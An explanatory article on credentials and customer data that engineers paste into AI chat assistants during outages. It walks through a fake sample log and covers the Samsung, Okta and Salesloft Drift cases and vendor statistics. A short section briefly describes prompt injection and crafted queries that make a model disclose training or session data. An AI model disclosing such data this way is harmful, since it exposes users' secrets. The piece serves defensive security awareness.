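# Credentials and customer data pasted into AI chat assistants during incident response

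## What leaks when an engineer pastes a log into an AI assistant?

Incident response is the work of diagnosing and ending an outage or a security breach, usually under time pressure. Some on-call engineers now paste error messages and configuration files into an AI chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. When they send the message, an outside company receives a copy of that text, which can include customer records and credentials (also called secrets), the strings that grant access to a system.

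### What the engineer has on screen

Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, reconstructed 20 outages at Google from written reviews and interviews with the first responders. Every engineer they interviewed had started with graphs of a service's health. Most teams looked at error rates, response times, traffic and recent software changes. They typically opened the logs, the records a program writes of its own activity, only after they had found the broken component and needed to identify the specific fault. Engineers who worked on a single product went to the logs sooner than the reliability specialists who cover many services.

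The pace varied. One specialist contained a serious failure in under 20 minutes. In another incident, an engineer was reading server logs while a colleague, trying to add capacity, removed a back-end server by mistake. Connecting the new errors to that change took much more searching through logs. The incidents were real, but Google did the research in 2019, before today's chat assistants, and deliberately excluded security problems.

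An assistant, like an engineer, needs logs to diagnose a failure. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large systems, describes diagnosis as a loop of observing the system, guessing at a cause and testing the guess. The observations come from measurements and logs, and the guesses from knowing how the system fits together. A chat assistant has broad knowledge of databases and error codes but can't see the current state of the engineer's system. If asked why a checkout page is failing, it can only list common causes. The log and the configuration let it rule out most of them. Diagnosis sometimes involves credentials too. Google suggests, as one test, connecting to a database with the application's own login to see whether the database is refusing connections.

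### The sample log

The ten log lines below come from an invented online shop whose checkout service is failing. Every value is fake, and the key pair is a dummy that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its documentation.

```
01 14:02:07 DEBUG env AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
02 14:02:07 DEBUG env AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY
03 14:02:09 INFO  POST /checkout/confirm
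04 14:02:09 DEBUG header Cookie: session=FAKE-SESSION-5d81c0a7
05 14:02:09 INFO  order 00-48213 customer dana.reed@example.com total 64.90
06 14:02:12 ERROR connect failed postgres://checkout:autumn26@orders-db.example:5432/orders
07 14:02:12 ERROR database: too many clients already
08 14:02:13 WARN  retry 3 of 3 failed, host pay-worker-03.corp.example
09 14:02:13 ERROR checkout failed after 4012 ms
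10 14:02:13 INFO  returned status 500 to customer
```

The database has run out of free connections. An assistant could work that out from lines 6 and 7 with the password blanked out, and it doesn't need the cloud key or Dana Reed's email address.

*Logging Sensitive Information*, developer guidance from the software company Guidewire, lists several kinds of credentials: passwords, API keys (which let one program call another), access tokens, session IDs, private keys and the secrets inside certificates. The sample log contains three credentials and two items that don't grant access on their own.

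Lines 1 and 2 contain the two halves of a **cloud key pair**. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains that the halves work only together. Whoever holds both has exactly the access their owner has, according to AWS's *Secure access keys*. A checkout service's keys might let a stranger read stored invoices, and an administrator's could let them delete servers. AWS also describes a way to use such keys to sign in to its web console without the second login factor. The shop's key starts with AKIA, which means it is long-term, so a stranger who finds it next year can still use it if nobody has revoked (disabled) it. A key starting with ASIA is temporary and expires after a short period. The remedy is rotation, which means creating a new key, moving the service over to it and revoking the old one.

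**The database address (line 6).** This line gives the user name, the password `autumn26`, the server and the name of the database. A stranger who can reach that server can log in as the checkout service and read orders, and perhaps change them. Many companies keep databases on a private network, which an intruder would have to get into first. The password has no expiry date. The shop can change it in a minute, but every program that uses it then needs the new value, and engineers are reluctant to risk breaking a second service during an outage. Someone evidently made this password up, so it may also work on other systems where the same person set the login.

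**The session token (line 4).** A website gives a visitor's browser a token at login, and the browser sends it back with every request so the visitor stays logged in. MDN's *Session management*, a reference for web developers, explains that someone who copies the token can impersonate the visitor without knowing the password. The token works until the session times out or the visitor logs out, which may be minutes or weeks depending on the site. The shop can revoke it sooner if its server keeps a list of sessions and can delete one. Some sites instead issue a signed token that contains all the session information. These tokens are hard to revoke, so MDN recommends giving them short expiry times.

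Intruders have used tokens from troubleshooting files in this way, though the known case involves a support desk and no AI assistant. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, routinely asked customers seeking support to upload recordings of browser activity. These recordings, called HAR files, can contain session tokens, as Okta (2023) acknowledged. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's security chief, Bradbury (2023), reported that an intruder had access to support files belonging to 134 customers between September 28 and October 17, 2023, and used still-valid tokens from those files to take over the sessions of five of them. Okta then revoked the tokens in the files it knew the intruder had opened.

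**The customer's details (line 5).** A stranger with Dana Reed's email address and order number can send her a convincing message about a payment problem, or ring the shop and pretend to be her. The order number loses its value after some months, but the email address may stay in use for decades, and the shop cannot revoke it. Deleting the address from the log might not hide her, because someone with a list of card payments might still identify her from the time and the exact total. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) cites researchers who identified individual Netflix subscribers by matching the company's data against a public film database, and warns that poorly anonymised logs carry a similar risk. The paper also finds that the field has no agreed definition of what is sensitive in a log, so two careful engineers could reasonably remove different lines.

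**The internal server name (line 8).** `pay-worker-03.corp.example` shows an attacker how the shop names its machines and that a payment worker exists, which helps someone already inside the network decide where to go next. The name alone grants no access. It stays accurate until the shop renames the server, which few would bother to do.

The shop can replace its credentials, but it cannot undo what a stranger has learned about Dana Reed. *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs* (Reyes, 2024), a talk by a security practitioner, makes the same distinction. Its mild case is an isolated internal API key, which the company rotates before moving on. Its more serious cases are personal data and customers' own passwords, which the company cannot rotate and may have to notify people about. The shop can force customers to reset their passwords on its own site, but not on other sites where they used the same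 ones. Even when a key can be rotated, doing so only prevents future use and does not protect data that someone copied while the key still worked.

### How secrets get into logs

Developers usually log passwords by accident. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, gives this mistake its own entry, *CWE-532*. One of the entry's real examples is a product whose verbose logging stored administrator credentials in a file that any user of the machine could read. The evidence on causes comes from ordinary software work and isn't specific to outages or AI. Reyes interviewed about a dozen engineers and identified six common causes, several of which are visible in the sample log.

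The cookie appears on line 4 because the software logged whole requests. A web request includes headers, short labelled fields sent before the content, and one of them holds the session token. The Home Office's *Securing application logging*, guidance for the British interior ministry's developers, warns that shared components may log full requests, responses or configuration, including tokens. An object that was once safe to log can become unsafe when someone adds a field to it.

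Lines 1 and 2 are an environment dump. Programs commonly get their settings from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system supplies at start-up. AWS recommends environment variables as one place to keep keys, so that the keys stay out of the source code. But a program that prints all its settings at start-up to help with debugging also prints the keys, even if the developer stored them as AWS recommends.

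Line 6 is a connection error. When a program fails to reach a database, the error often includes the address it tried, which contains the password. Reyes describes a related case in which the developer deliberately did not log the error, but an error-monitoring service captured the password because it recorded every variable in use when the error occurred.

The amount of sensitive data in a log can also depend on the log level, the setting that controls how much detail a program records. Reyes describes a production system designed on the assumption that it would log only warnings and more serious events. When someone switched it to DEBUG, the most detailed level in that account, new secrets appeared in the logs. The Home Office tells its developers to keep DEBUG off in production. But engineers most want extra detail during an outage, and Google mentions turning on verbose logging as a troubleshooting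 step, while cautioning that it slows the system down. The logs of a failing service may therefore contain more secrets than the logs of the same service in normal operation. This is an inference from how log levels work; none of these sources measured it.

Credentials also end up in logs for two reasons unrelated to the developer's logging code. Some sites email people a login link, which is itself a credential, and the web server records that link in its ordinary log of visited addresses. People also sometimes type their password into the user name box.

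### Where the pasted text goes

When the engineer copies the log lines, they go onto the clipboard. A computer with clipboard history switched on keeps them after the next copy, and some systems also sync the clipboard to the owner's other devices. Once the engineer pastes the lines into the assistant's web page, any browser extension with permission to read that page can read them. An employer that inspects its staff's web traffic may also record a copy. Encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers in transit, but the assistant's service receives it in readable form.

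That service normally saves the message to the conversation history so that the engineer can reopen the chat later. It then assembles the prompt, which is everything sent to the model in one request. The pasted log is only part of the prompt. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of an industry list of risks, mentions developer instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents among the material that users do not see. The prompt usually includes earlier messages too, because the model keeps nothing between requests. If the engineer pastes the log and then asks nineteen follow-up questions, the service may well send the AWS key to the model twenty times.

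The company that offers the chat assistant may send the pasted log to a separate inference provider, which runs the model. Some products also use a router, which forwards each request to one of several providers. Each of these companies receives the log as readable text and can record it. The provider holds the text in memory while the model answers, and sometimes in a cache to speed up the next request. A key in the log could enter a model only if the provider later used the conversation for training, because answering a prompt does not change the model.

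In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) say that a single pasted key can end up in conversation history, execution logs, the assistant's long-term memory, searchable stores of past text, generated code and error reports. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a product for keeping keys away from models, and they list possible locations without counting copies at any real service. Still, their argument that it is hard to tell afterwards how far the damage extends is reasonable, since the engineer can see the chat but not the systems behind it.

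A model may also repeat pasted keys and passwords in its answers, according to the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man. If an engineer asks for a corrected configuration file, it may well contain the password `autumn26`, which the engineer could then copy into a ticket or a shared code repository. How long the provider keeps its own copies depends on the product and the contract. An agent, an assistant that can itself read files and run commands, can send the same data to the provider without anyone pasting it.

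### Attacks that make an assistant disclose data

Security people use the phrase "sensitive information disclosure" both for a user entering sensitive data into an AI system and for the system exposing such data to somebody. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranked it second in its August 2026 list of risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, ranked first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the typical disclosure as users accidentally entering sensitive data that the system later exposes to somebody.

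The shop's data leaks when the provider receives the sample log, including the AWS key, even if no model ever repeats any of it. This leak requires no attack and no malfunction in the assistant. Google's *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, a guide for Android developers, describes attacks on data the assistant already holds, in which someone crafts questions to make a model reveal its training data or details from a user's session.

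Disclosure ranks second in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, but this is poor evidence of how often engineers paste credentials into chatbots. Invicti reports that OWASP checked the ranking against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and that disclosure was the only risk on which the practitioners' vote and the data fully agreed. However, those databases record flaws in products. An engineer who pastes a live password into a chatbot that works as intended has not found a flaw and would not normally file a report.

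## Why do engineers paste secrets while they are troubleshooting?

An engineer could delete the password from line 6 of the sample log before asking for help, and the answer would be just as good. Engineers may leave secrets in because they are in a hurry, they want to give the assistant as much context as possible, secrets are hard to spot in long output, their employer's approved tool is slow or doesn't exist, or they think the chat is private.

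Researchers have barely studied pasting secrets during outages, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from a survey of public employees, experiments with fraudulent messages, interviews about ordinary programming, and breaches of support desks and websites where people had left credentials.

### Time pressure

*The impact of time pressure on cybersecurity behaviour* (Chowdhury, Adam and Skinner, 2019) reviews 21 studies of security behaviour under time pressure. It concludes that heavy workloads and deadlines can make this behaviour worse, but describes the research as scant.

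*Working conditions and cybersecurity* (Gerdenitsch and Wurhofer, 2023) analysed survey answers that 214 employees of four public organisations gave in autumn 2017. The employees rated, on five-point scales, how much they knew about security, how often they were pressed for time and how well they followed the security rules. Those under more time pressure did not report following the rules any less, and the correlation was close to zero (0.10).

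Knowledge was less strongly associated with compliance when employees were under more time pressure. Among employees with very little time pressure, each extra point of knowledge was associated with 0.64 points more compliance. Among those under the heaviest pressure, the increase was 0.03 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

If the same holds during an outage, an engineer who knows that logs contain keys may handle a key much as an untrained colleague would. That assumption is very uncertain because the respondents were municipal staff, with an average age of 49, describing their own behaviour in the normal rush of their jobs rather than in an emergency. The survey also took all its measurements at one time, so it can't show what caused what.

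Two experiments deliberately put people under time pressure. In one of them, *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, about 170 people judged whether simulated online material was legitimate or fraudulent. The researchers scored them on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart, where zero means guessing. The group under time pressure averaged 1.70 and the group without it averaged 2.49. But scores varied widely within each group, and time pressure accounted for less than 5% of the variation.

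In *Email fraud*, people sorted genuine emails from fraudulent ones, and again made slightly fewer correct decisions under time pressure. No participant got every email right or every email wrong, and the researchers suggested that falling for a fraud is partly a matter of chance. However, the review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* mentions research in which the urgency of a phishing email made no difference to how people processed it.

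These experiments measured whether people can spot a trick, but nobody is trying to trick the engineer with the failing checkout. The engineer only has to stop and read the copied text before sending it, and nothing on the screen reminds them to. Being in a hurry may well matter more for an optional check like this than for a judgement that an experimenter demands, but neither experiment tested that. Log length must matter too, because anyone could check the ten-line sample log in under a minute, while a real log can run to thousands of lines.

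Time pressure probably contributes, but on this evidence its effect is modest. It can't be the whole explanation, because people also paste confidential material on quiet days.

### The wish for a better answer

The best recent evidence on how engineers think about this comes from ordinary programming work. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked 15 professional software engineers how they handle security when they work with AI. The engineers were recruited between November 2025 and January 2026, and all had between one and five years of experience. One said that "the more context you give, the more refined the answer". Another keeps detailed prompt templates that describe the application's structure and supplies them before asking for anything.

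The engineer who praised context also advised colleagues to leave out anything that would expose client details, security keys or the system's design. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but an engineer with the sample log can't follow both without editing it first. The engineer who gave the advice also complained that, when given too much context, the assistant mixes material from earlier in a chat into later answers, even when told not to.

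After the interviews, 14 of the 15 participants thought aloud while doing a programming task with Gemini's command-line tool. They could add a profile-update feature, start a new project or fix a bug that put users' uploaded files in the wrong folders. Six worked on the bug, including one who attempted all three tasks. The researchers left security out of the instructions to see who would raise it.

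According to the paper's main account, none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although one passage puts the number at 12 of 14. Only two participants noticed security problems that weren't mentioned in the task. One of them, with about 18 months of experience, caught a flaw that would have let any user edit anyone else's profile. Several engineers who didn't mention security had discussed the relevant risks in the interview minutes earlier. Whether participants had started work before or after AI tools became common did not predict who did well.

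This resembles the survey result, in that people knew about the risk and did not act on it. But the study did not test pasting, so it is not evidence that engineers paste keys. The tasks contained no credentials to leak, and the missing security requirements concerned the code the engineers asked for, not the text they sent. The sample is also small, and Bappy and colleagues call the study exploratory. It does show that engineers tend to describe the job they want done and leave security for the review afterwards, which is too late for a secret in a prompt because it has already left the company.

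The engineers believed that fuller prompts produced better answers, but the researchers did not measure whether they did. Their belief is clearly true up to a point, since an assistant can do little without the error messages. The engineer also doesn't yet know what the fault is, so can't be sure which lines are safe to cut.

Occasionally the secret itself is evidence of the fault. If the shop's password contained an @ sign, many programs would misread the database address because they treat that character as the end of the password. An assistant could spot the mistake only if it saw the @. The engineer could still send an invented password with an @ in the same place, but that takes some thought and requires having partly solved the problem already.

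### Samsung, 2023

The best-known case of staff giving company material to a chatbot is mostly about context. *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), a report in a Korean business magazine, described three disclosures at Samsung's semiconductor division. The division began allowing ChatGPT on 11 March 2023, and the report appeared on 30 March, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 768*.

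One employee hit an error while running a program that downloads data from a database of equipment measurements, copied all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a solution. Another entered the full code of a program that identifies defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with another app and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

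Each employee's motive is clear from the request, since ChatGPT could not repair, optimise or summarise material it hadn't been given. The first employee was troubleshooting, but there is no mention of an outage, password or key in the reports. The Samsung case is therefore evidence that people send whole files of confidential material when they want help with ordinary work. We can't tell from it what the same people would do while a service was down.

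In response, Samsung said it would investigate the employees and warned staff that it might block ChatGPT if another leak occurred. It also limited each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly a thousand characters of English text. The limit would have stopped someone from pasting a long program, but not the sample log, which is about 640 bytes with its AWS key, database password and session token intact.

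In early May, Samsung went further and banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar programs for work (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). It then described the ban as temporary in a revised memo.

Nobody has shown that Samsung's secrets became available to every ChatGPT user, though people often retell the story that way. Jeong wrote that the employees' code had gone in as "learning data" for an American company, and that secrets typed into ChatGPT *can* reach an unspecified number of people. According to Gordon, OpenAI said at the time that it could use what people submitted to train its models. But permission to train on a text doesn't mean that a model will learn it, or that a stranger could retrieve it if the model did. CIO Dive described disclosure to other users as a fear. The reports identify no outsider who obtained the code and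 no misuse of it, and Tom's Hardware noted that Samsung declined to confirm or deny the leaks.

Samsung lost control of the copies of the text entered into ChatGPT. It told its staff that such text goes to an outside server and that the company cannot get it back.

Samsung had just approved ChatGPT in the division where the leaks happened, with a notice telling staff not to enter private information. Its phone and appliance division still prohibited it. The case counts against the idea that people leak because their employer gives them no approved tool. Samsung still concluded that a safer tool would help. Within weeks of the leaks it was considering its own AI service, and in May it promised internal tools for translating and summarising documents.

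The interviews add little on this point. One engineer told Bappy and colleagues that senior managers at first discouraged outside AI tools because they feared leaks, but the paper does not report whether staff used the tools anyway. Nobody in these sources complains that an approved tool is too slow. It's reasonable to guess that an engineer with a failing checkout won't wait two days for access to the company's own assistant, but these sources don't confirm it.

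### Files and logs sent to support desks

The best evidence about credentials shared during troubleshooting comes from support desks. Customers send a company diagnostic material, which may include secrets, and the company stores it. No AI assistant received the secrets in the two cases below, but what the customers did is very similar to pasting secrets into one.

In 2023, an intruder opened HAR files, which are browser recordings, in Okta's support system. Customers had sent the files because Okta asked for them so its support staff could replay what the customers' browsers did. Okta recommends removing credentials and tokens before sending a file, but the same session token can appear many times, once for each request, so deleting only the visible copy leaves the others in the file.

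On 2 October, an engineer at BeyondTrust, a security company, sent Okta a HAR file that contained a valid token. Thirty minutes later, someone used that engineer's Okta account to try to create an administrator account with full privileges, BeyondTrust's technology chief told Krebs on Security (2023). BeyondTrust caught the attack as it happened.

The password company 1Password had a similar experience a few days earlier. According to its incident report, which ccinfo.nl reposted, a member of its IT team made a HAR file at Okta's request and uploaded it. An intruder then used the same session to enter 1Password's Okta administration pages, change a setting for signing in to its Google systems, and request a list of administrators, which triggered an email to the IT team member.

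When 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, Okta suspected malware or phishing at the customer's end. Its investigators missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because the intruder had opened files through a general file list, which produced a different kind of log entry from opening a file inside a support case. On 13 October, BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the intruder had used, which helped them find the downloads.

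The theft of credentials that customers had sent for troubleshooting seems to have begun with a password that an Okta employee had stored somewhere convenient. Bradbury also reported that the employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop and saved the support system's password there, and that somebody had most likely compromised that account or the employee's own device.

Okta had asked for those files, but Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received passwords and keys from customers even though it does not ask for them. It discovered this after a much larger theft in August 2025, which began with Drift, a website chatbot owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. Thieves obtained the tokens for those connections and used them to export data from one company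 after another. CyberScoop quoted a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the campaign ran from at least 8 to 18 August, and that the thieves searched the exported data for credentials: passwords, access tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake, and AWS keys beginning with AKIA. Line 1 of the sample log contains a string in that AWS key format. Larsen, Lin and their colleagues work for Google, whose Mandiant unit Salesloft hired to investigate.

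The thieves spent several days studying Cloudflare's Salesforce system, then copied the text of its support cases in a little over three minutes on 17 August. Cloudflare (2025) searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The stolen text did not include attachments, so somebody had typed or pasted the tokens into the body of a case. Cloudflare explained that customers may paste keys or logs when they are troubleshooting, and told them to treat anything they had ever shared that way as compromised. Cloudflare had itself been affected as a customer in 2023, when it was one of the five Okta customers whose sessions the intruder took over.

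The Okta case shows that people send working credentials to an outside company while troubleshooting, and that an intruder can use them within the hour. The Drift thefts show that criminals see old support cases as a good place to look for credentials. Both cases are closer to incident response than the Samsung case is.

Neither shows that an outage makes people more careless. Okta and Cloudflare did not say how many of the customers had a service down at the time, and many support cases are about a setting that someone can't get to work. Cloudflare also did not say why customers sent each of the 104 tokens. Some may have missed a token in a long log, and others may have sent one on purpose to show which account they meant. Applying this evidence to AI assistants is also an inference. It seems fairly safe as far as the engineer's behavior is concerned, since someone who pastes an unedited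 log into a support case would probably paste it into a chat too.

### The belief that nobody else will see it

It is hard to find out what people believed when they pasted something. The most striking attempt is watchTowr's *Stop Putting Your Passwords Into Random Websites*, which examined JSONFormatter and CodeBeautify, two websites that lay out jumbled code and data neatly. Both had a save button that created a link for sharing the result, and a public page listing recently saved items, so anyone could read what other people had saved.

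watchTowr collected more than 80,000 saved items, covering five years of JSONFormatter and one year of CodeBeautify, and found thousands of secrets in them. The company sells a service that finds this kind of exposure, and it picked out its examples for their shock value. The material was bad enough without any help. It included database passwords, cloud keys, private keys, bank customers' identity checks, and what appeared to be somebody's entire store of AWS secrets. The Hacker News' *Years of JSONFormatter and CodeBeautify Leaks Expose Thousands of Passwords* (2025) reported the findings that November.

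Several examples fit the explanation that engineers overlook secrets in long output. An employee of a large consulting firm uploaded a tool's complete configuration file, which included GitHub tokens. A company that stores data for other businesses exposed a cloud configuration file containing four kinds of login. In each case, the person may have been thinking about the file's layout and not about the credentials in it.

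One upload from a government body contained few if any passwords, though it did include internal addresses and default administrator names. It was a script of more than 1,000 lines for setting up a server, and it fetched most of the credentials when it ran. The script exposed less because the colleagues who wrote it had been careful, not because the person who uploaded it was more careful than the others.

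watchTowr's explanation for all this is that users did not grasp what "save" and a shareable link meant. That is a guess from the outside, since it did not interview anyone, and one of its own examples doesn't fit. Somebody at a firm that runs security for other companies had saved a new employee's welcome email, which contained logins for the firm and for a large American bank. The email was not in a format that the site could tidy. As watchTowr points out, the person had probably used the site just to get a link to send to someone. Such a person knew that the text could be shared and presumably assumed that only the recipient would ever find it.

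watchTowr tested whether anyone else was reading the saved items by planting canary credentials, which are harmless working credentials that raise an alarm when used. It set the saved pages to expire after 24 hours. The alarm went off 48 hours after the upload, so someone had copied the credentials while the page was up and tried them a day after it expired. JSONFormatter has since switched off saving, but CodeBeautify's public list was still open when Help Net Security checked it for *Popular code formatting sites are exposing credentials and other secrets*.

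The sites are an imperfect comparison with AI chat because a chat assistant doesn't normally publish a list of recent conversations, but they do suggest that convenience matters. Most code editors can tidy the same data without sending it anywhere, so these users probably did not lack a safe tool. According to watchTowr, the sites appear near the top of search results, which may have been reason enough for many people to use them.

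There is little evidence on whether engineers think AI chats are private, and it is mixed. After the leaks, Samsung evidently thought it needed to tell staff that ChatGPT stores their text on someone else's servers. But the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed repeatedly raised worries about exposing code and credentials, and one complained that AI companies aren't open about what they do with the material. Engineers with that worry don't think the chat is private, so if they paste a key anyway, it's more likely that they didn't see it or cared more about getting the answer.

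## How often do credentials and customer data end up in prompts?

In the largest published count, one company found a credential in about one prompt in 3,800. The rate was about 14 times higher in coding tools, but this is based on only about 340 keys. Personal details, which include customer records, are far more common, and another company found them in about one conversation in 17. Both companies sell software that prevents leaks. They studied ordinary office work, so their figures don't measure what happens during outages.

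Other published figures run as high as 77%, mostly because they count something else. Some sources count prompts, while others count conversations, triggered rules, employees who share sensitive material, or companies that have had at least one leak. Headline writers often substitute one of these measures for another.

### Prompts seen by monitoring software

Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads. Employees of the company's American and British customers sent them to 665 AI tools through their browsers, where Harmonic's product can inspect them. Harmonic found 579,113 instances of sensitive data, or 2.6 for every hundred prompts and uploads. Credentials accounted for 5,903 of these instances, or about 1%, which is roughly one for every 3,800 prompts and uploads.

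The 2.6% figure is a poor guide to how often people paste passwords, because Harmonic's definition of "sensitive" is mainly commercial. Program code made up 26.5% of the instances, legal text 22.3% and material on mergers and acquisitions 12.6%.

Of the sensitive instances, 98,034 (16.9%) went through free or personal accounts, but some press summaries present that number as the total. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) refers to "the 98,034 instances involving sensitive data", and Watson (2026), in *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk*, uses similar wording. Dividing that number by 22.4 million gives a rate about six times too low. Watson also reports the 579,000 instances as 579,000 prompts, but if Harmonic counts a prompt twice when it contains both a contract and a sales forecast, the share of prompts with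 sensitive data is below 2.6%.

Engineers use coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Harmonic recorded about 89,000 prompts to these two and 27 similar products, with 2,637 sensitive instances. Access keys made up 12.8% of those instances, or roughly one key for every 260 prompts (about 340 in total). However, programmers mostly use these assistants inside a code editor or a terminal, which browser monitoring would miss, so the 89,000 prompts may come from an unusual minority.

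Harmonic's rates also vary for reasons that probably have little to do with employees' behaviour. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports that Harmonic classed 8.5% of prompts as risky in the last quarter of 2024. The share was 4.37% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025), and Harmonic put it at 2.6% for 2025 as a whole. The second-quarter analysis covered a million prompts to some 300 tools, while the annual one covered more than twice as many tools. The annual total includes 4.1 million prompts to translation services, which rarely contained anything Harmonic considered sensitive. Including them lowers the average even if nobody changes what they paste into ChatGPT.

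Uploaded files contain sensitive content much more often than prompts do. Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* reports that about 22% of the 20,000 files in the second-quarter analysis contained sensitive content, and that the share rose to 26.4% in the next quarter. Attaching a whole log is closer to uploading a file than to typing a question. Neither figure separates credentials from business documents.

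Harmonic's most specific published figures on customer data are from late 2024. Of the risky prompts, 45.8% could have exposed customer data, including billing and authentication details. That is about 3.9% of all prompts, under the broader definition Harmonic seems to have used at the time.

LayerX, which sells browser security, also works from browser data, but it counts conversations. Its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found sensitive data in 6.48% of employees' AI conversations. Personal data appeared in 5.81% of conversations, and "IT and security" data in 0.94%. The personal category includes customer records, so Dana Reed's email address in the sample log would count, but so would a colleague's name in a draft email. The IT category includes API tokens and private keys for logging in to servers, as well as IP addresses, which identify machines on a network. IP addresses appear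 in many server logs and grant no access, so the share of conversations with a credential could be well below 0.94%.

Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) repeats many of LayerX's usage figures. Akamai recently bought LayerX and got access to its data, so the figures the two reports share come from the same measurement.

LayerX's best-known figure is its 2025 claim that 77% of employees paste company data into AI tools. That can hardly mean 77% of all employees, because LayerX's 2026 report found that only 48% had used AI at work. If it means 77% of those who use AI, it would be about 37% of all employees. The claim also covers company data of any kind, and it may count someone who pastes a harmless paragraph once the same as someone who pastes keys every day.

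The 2025 report also drew on browser data, according to The Hacker News (2025). It found personal or payment-card information in 40% of uploaded files and sensitive regulated material in 22% of pasted text, as People Matters reported. These figures can't be compared directly with the 6.48% from a year later, which is a share of conversations.

Companies that sell leak prevention have an interest in large numbers, and a broad definition of "sensitive" produces them. But their samples may bias the numbers downward. Harmonic describes its customers as security-conscious, and people who know that software is checking their prompts may take more care. Harmonic's credential count is too small to help much in selling its product, which is a mild reason to trust the count.

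### Uploads that broke a rule

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data leaving an organisation and logs, warns about or blocks it. Zscaler sells DLP as part of a service that filters companies' internet traffic. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) describes figures Zscaler published in June 2026 as a 93% rise in sensitive uploads.

The 93% appears to measure growth in all the data that staff sent to AI tools, sensitive or not. The article later applies the figure to employees "transferring enterprise data to AI tools", next to a total of 18,033 terabytes for the year. Grammarly, a writing assistant, accounted for 38% of the transfers. Heavier use of AI would produce this growth even if everyone had become more careful.

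Zscaler separately counted 410 million data loss prevention (DLP) violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, up 99% from the year before. The violations involved financial records, personal information, source code and health data, among other things. Palmer does not say what share involved credentials.

It is also unclear what counts as one violation. A 99% rise to 410 million implies about 206 million violations for ChatGPT alone in 2024. But Zscaler had earlier reported 4.2 million across AI applications for that year, according to a summary in Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025). Zscaler must have used different units in the two reports, perhaps counting every match with a rule in one and distinct events in the other. The Claremont summary also describes 1.3 million social security numbers as "leaked" to AI tools, although it introduces the data as incidents that Zscaler had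 blocked. If the blocking worked, people tried to send these numbers but they never reached an AI provider.

### What employees and managers report

*AI Agents at Work 2026* (Okta, 2026), a survey published by a company that sells login systems, found that 16% of employees reported sharing login credentials and passwords with AI tools. This is the most direct survey figure on credentials, but it covers agents and writing assistants as well as chatbots. It also doesn't separate employees who deliberately give an agent a login to do a job from those who overlook a password in a pasted log.

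Okta's 16% is compatible with Harmonic's rate of one prompt in 3,800. LayerX's average user had 36 conversations of about five prompts each, or roughly 180 prompts. If credentials were scattered at random at Harmonic's rate, about 5% of such users would have sent at least one. At LayerX's rate of 0.94% of conversations, the share would be about 29%. Okta's figure falls between the two. The comparison is crude because a few people do most of the prompting, but it shows that a sizeable share of staff can send credentials even when very few prompts contain them.

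The National Cybersecurity Alliance (2025), a non-profit, ran a larger survey with CybSafe, which sells software for managing risky staff behaviour. They asked more than 6,500 people in seven countries about sensitive work information in general. ASIS International reported the result under the headline *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. The result has no separate figure for passwords.

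Managers' accounts are less direct evidence. In a survey published in November 2026 by BlackFog, which sells software to stop data theft, 47% of security leaders said their organisation had experienced a sensitive data exposure through an AI tool. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) adds that 77% of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved, as the Samsung exposure did. This figure is unrelated to LayerX's 77%.

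The 47% can't be turned into a rate, because a firm with one exposed document counts the same as a firm with a thousand exposed keys, and a large firm is more likely to have had at least one case. Only 48% of respondents said they could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so some of those who reported no exposure may have had no way to detect one.

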